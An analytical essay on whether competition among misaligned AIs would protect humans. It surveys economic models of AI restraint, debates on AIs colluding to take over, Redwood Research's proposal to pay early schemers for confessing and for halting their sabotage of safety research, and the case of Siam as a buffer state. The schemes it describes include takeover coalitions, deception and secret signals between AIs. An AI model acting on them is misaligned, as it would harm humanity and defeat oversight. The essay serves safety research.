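Suppose the local AI can take 100 tonnes of zinc this year. If it does, people leave, and it gets only 20 tonnes in each later year. If it takes 60 tonnes, people stay and it can take 60 every year. Thompson's condition for restraint is that the AI's discounted later losses from driving people away are at least as large as its immediate gain from taking everything. Here, taking 60 is at least as good for the AI if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. Thompson expects AIs to be patient enough, since they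 have no natural lifespan.

In Thompson's account, AIs also have reasons for restraint that don't depend on rivalry. If the AIs collude, so that people can't turn to a competitor, a patient AI still has reason to leave them enough to keep working, much as a dictator does better to tax a population than to ruin it. An AI with only one chance to steal still can't take zinc that nobody has produced, so people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it paid in advance. If buying zinc was worth 50 to the AI and its next best activity was worth 30, it would agree as long as it discounted the delayed delivery by no more than 40 percent.

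The models differ mainly in whether AIs need what humans produce. In Thompson's example, the AI loses zinc when people leave or stop working. Suppose instead that it could seize the mines and get 70 tonnes a year from them with its own robots. By taking everything, it would get 100 tonnes this year and 70 in every later year, more than the 60 a year it would get through restraint. The AI's patience would no longer protect people. Their option to leave wouldn't protect them either, because the AI would lose nothing when they went.

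Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than humans at mining might leave the work to them and use its computing power for something more valuable. Mohseni accepts that people might then add to the AI's output, but points out that what they add also has to be worth more than the resources they use. If people add 5 units but use land and energy that could give the AI another 20, the AI does better without them.

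Thompson also discusses an AI that doesn't rely on humans. It would have little reason to steal what they produce, but it might still harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to stop. But they would need to offer something it wanted, which is harder when it can supply itself.

The two papers also define success differently. Thompson asks whether humans avoid complete ruin, while Mohseni asks whether they are as well off as before AI. People who lose 60 percent of their zinc every year could meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's. The restraint Thompson describes depends on at least one rival taking less than the local AI. If a shared flaw made all the AIs take the same amount, people would gain nothing by moving.

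*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds a similar need for variety in a gentler setting, where a user consults several misaligned AIs. Competition between them can be nearly as good for the user as a perfectly aligned AI if some weighted average of the AIs' goals is close to the user's own. For example, a patient who cares equally about the cost and safety of a treatment could consult one AI that cares only about cost and another that cares only about safety. But if both AIs also wanted to sell as much treatment as possible, every average of their goals would include that bias. The result also depends on the patient making the final choice, because an AI that could impose a treatment wouldn't have to compete for the patient's approval.

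### Whose promises an AI would believe

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version of the scenario, AIs kill everyone by 2030. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by then, the second-strongest could fit people's buildings with sensors and air filters against a biological attack. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo answered that such defences could work if a friendly AI were close behind the leader, but he expected power to be too concentrated by that point.

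In the discussion that followed, Lukas Finnveden said that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. A commenter called GideonF doubted this, arguing that if there were three such AIs, one might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources than by joining the other two for a third.

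Whether the AI should accept that offer depends on how much it trusts humans to keep their word. If the plot has a 90 percent chance of success, a third of the gains is worth 30 percent of the total on average. If the AI thinks it and humans have a 50 percent chance of beating the other two, it should accept the 80 percent only if it thinks humans are at least 75 percent likely to keep their word.

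Tom Davidson thought humans could make more credible promises than misaligned AIs, because humans can use legal institutions they are committed to upholding, while an AI that plans to lie and break the law to seize power is harder to believe. He compared this to revolutions, whose winners often turn on one another because they have weakened the rule of law. A single group of misaligned AIs that sided with humans would also be enough to expose the rest.

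Finnveden replied that instead of relying on promises, the AIs could try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. For example, one AI might control the chip factories and another the power stations, so that neither could do without the other. Davidson answered that humans could make such arrangements too, and would also have the courts, but accepted that AIs might be more willing to go through with them. Finnveden doubted that a few people could do it without a government, because they couldn't give an AI legal rights that nobody would later revoke, or weapons to defend its share.

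The two also disagreed about whether humans would make a large enough offer. Finnveden put the chance below 50 percent, even if the offer could prevent a takeover, and pointed out that giving away most of the future would be a serious loss in itself. Davidson replied that only a few people need to agree to the offer, and that some AIs would accept much less.

The share of the world an AI would need to be offered to refuse a plot depends on whether additional resources matter less to it the more it has. Suppose a plot has a 20 percent chance of giving an AI half the world. An AI that cares equally about every additional unit of resources would need a guaranteed 10 percent of the world to refuse. An AI that values a share at the square root of its size would need only 2 percent. Doubt about human promises raises both amounts. If each AI thought people were only 50 percent likely to keep their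 promise, the first would need an offer of 20 percent and the second 8 percent.

Davidson's point about courts concerns whether an AI can trust people, but Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't trust the AI. They couldn't check whether a superintelligence meant to keep its side of a bargain, or force it to, and it would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to verify its intentions, it could give them tools designed to mislead. A court is little help unless it can enforce a ruling against the AI. Mohseni makes a similar point about laws meant to outlast human leverage. Either another AI has to enforce the laws, which leaves people dependent on that AI's concern for them, or the AI has to be built so that it can't break the laws.

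People may be able to get better terms while they can still stop AI development. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans halt the development of more capable AI if they expect to be worse off under the later agreement. An AI that could commit to better terms would have reason to do so, because otherwise it might never get to grow. Without such a commitment, people may stop development even when both sides could have gained from continuing. In one computed example with an AI that didn't care about humans, this happened in 65 percent of the scenarios. Mohseni therefore recommends creating ways for AIs to make binding commitments before people lose the power to halt them.

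### Faster talks between AIs

Ruthenis has also argued that rival AIs could reach a deal with one another before seriously considering an offer from humans. In one analogy, two industrial nations want to colonise a small tribe's land, and they hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the nations meet with each other much more often than with the tribe. Before the tribe's next meeting, the nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in another dispute, and its rival works out what is going on and makes a better offer. The nations then cooperate against the tribe, though they still hate each other.

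AIs might be able to exchange thousands of proposals in the time it takes a government to consider one. Davidson thought that AIs would be no better at communicating with one another than with humans, but even if they could say the same things to both, humans would take longer to reply. Speed helps AIs find a deal, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep it. If one AI expects another to cheat after the takeover, more promises would do little to reassure it.

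Humans could also make an offer that required no negotiation. The earlier plot by five equal AIs had a 60 percent chance of success and was worth 12 percent of the prize to each. Suppose people publicly promised a reward worth 15 percent of the prize to the first AI that reported such a plot. To match the reward, the plotters would have to promise an AI a quarter of the gains, since 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Promising a quarter to all five would take 125 percent of the prize. No division would therefore give every AI as much as it could get by reporting the others, however quickly they negotiated.

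Having several rival AIs gives humans an advantage, because humans have to reward only one informer while the plotters have to satisfy every member. But an AI would have to believe that it could be the first to inform and that people would understand its report, stop the plot and reward it. The offer would fail if the AI expected people to shut it down along with the others.

### Paying AIs before they become dangerous

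Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes how people might make such promises more believable. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. The proposal focuses on schemers that have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future and that expect more capable AIs to replace them soon. In return for payment, an AI would admit that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and reveal what it knew about security flaws and secret signals between AIs.

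Suppose a later AI has a 40 percent chance of taking over, and an early AI's help would reduce this to 20 percent. Humans would then keep control 80 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, so they could promise the early AI up to a quarter of the future without being worse off. If the early AI has a 0.5 percent chance of getting everything on its own, a promised share of about 0.6 percent would be enough to win its help, provided it was sure humans would keep the promise. Even if it thought they were only 10 percent likely to do so, it should accept anything above about 6 percent.

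Humans have an advantage over a later AI in making deals with an early AI, because humans already exist. The early AI could help its successor in the hope of a reward, but the two couldn't agree on terms beforehand. Redwood Research compares this to betraying a besieged city and hoping that the conquering army will be grateful. The advantage would matter less if the later AI had similar goals, since the early AI would then get much of what it wanted without a reward. One suggestion in the proposal is therefore to change the training data between generations so that misaligned AIs are less likely to share goals.

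An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't sue a company that breaks a promise to it. A foundation could instead hold the AI's payment, and its trustees would represent the AI's interests within the law. Most of the payment would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal. This partly answers Ruthenis's objection, because people wouldn't have to judge the AI's honesty immediately, and the AI would have a stake in humans remaining in control. The AI would also have to remember the deal, which its developers could arrange by training it on documents about the agreement.

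Credibility is still the main obstacle. Developers routinely tell AIs things that aren't true, for example during tests, so an AI might assume that an offer of payment was another test. One proposal is that developers promise never to lie in messages that carry a marker only they can produce. They could also build a record of paying AIs for small, immediate favours. Some AIs might claim to be schemers just to get the money, so payment would have to depend on whether an AI was really misaligned and able to help.

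The proposal is less promising for stronger AIs. An AI that has a good chance of taking over and wants as many resources as possible may reject any offer smaller than a large share of future resources. An AI that wants something limited, such as its own well-being or better treatment of animals, could be satisfied with much less. People are therefore most likely to get a good deal from AIs that are too weak to take over or that don't want very much.

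### Siam between Britain and France

A weaker party has sometimes survived between stronger rivals. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence in the late nineteenth century while Britain and France colonised its neighbours. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) notes that writers have given many different reasons for this exception.

One reason was an agreement between the rivals, Britain and France. On 15 January 1896, they promised not to send forces into the basin of the Menam, the river that runs through central Siam, unless they did so together to protect the country's independence. In a dispatch printed in The Gazette, Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, called this the agreement's most important provision. The two powers also agreed not to seek special privileges in the area or help a third power do anything they had promised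 not to do. Britain and France confirmed these terms in 1904.

Siam didn't negotiate these protections. UK Parliament's *Declaration between Great Britain and France* lists only those two powers as parties. The promise also covered only part of Siam, and it left in place special clauses from an earlier treaty between France and Siam for a 25-kilometre-wide strip along the Mekong.

Siam's position gave it leverage like that of a supplier nobody can undercut. No other country could take its place between the British and French colonies, and each power had reason to keep it out of the other's hands. Siam used this leverage to improve its terms, but it also gave up land to get them. According to *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations 1900-1909*, it transferred its rights over four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return, Britain gave up its legal jurisdiction over British subjects in Siam and lent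 the country £4 million for a railway.

Most countries in this position have been less fortunate. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely than other states to lose their independence. Each rival fears that the other will seize the country between them, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Rivals can also agree to divide the country, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland in the eighteenth century. Fazal describes the exceptions as rare cases in which something limits the rivals' resources or their incentives to invade.

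If misaligned AIs each feared what the others could do with human land and factories, they might agree to leave humans independent as a buffer, as Britain and France did with central Siam. But they would have to keep a treaty with each other, and the argument from disunity rests on the expectation that they can't. If they couldn't, each would have a reason to seize those resources before the others did.
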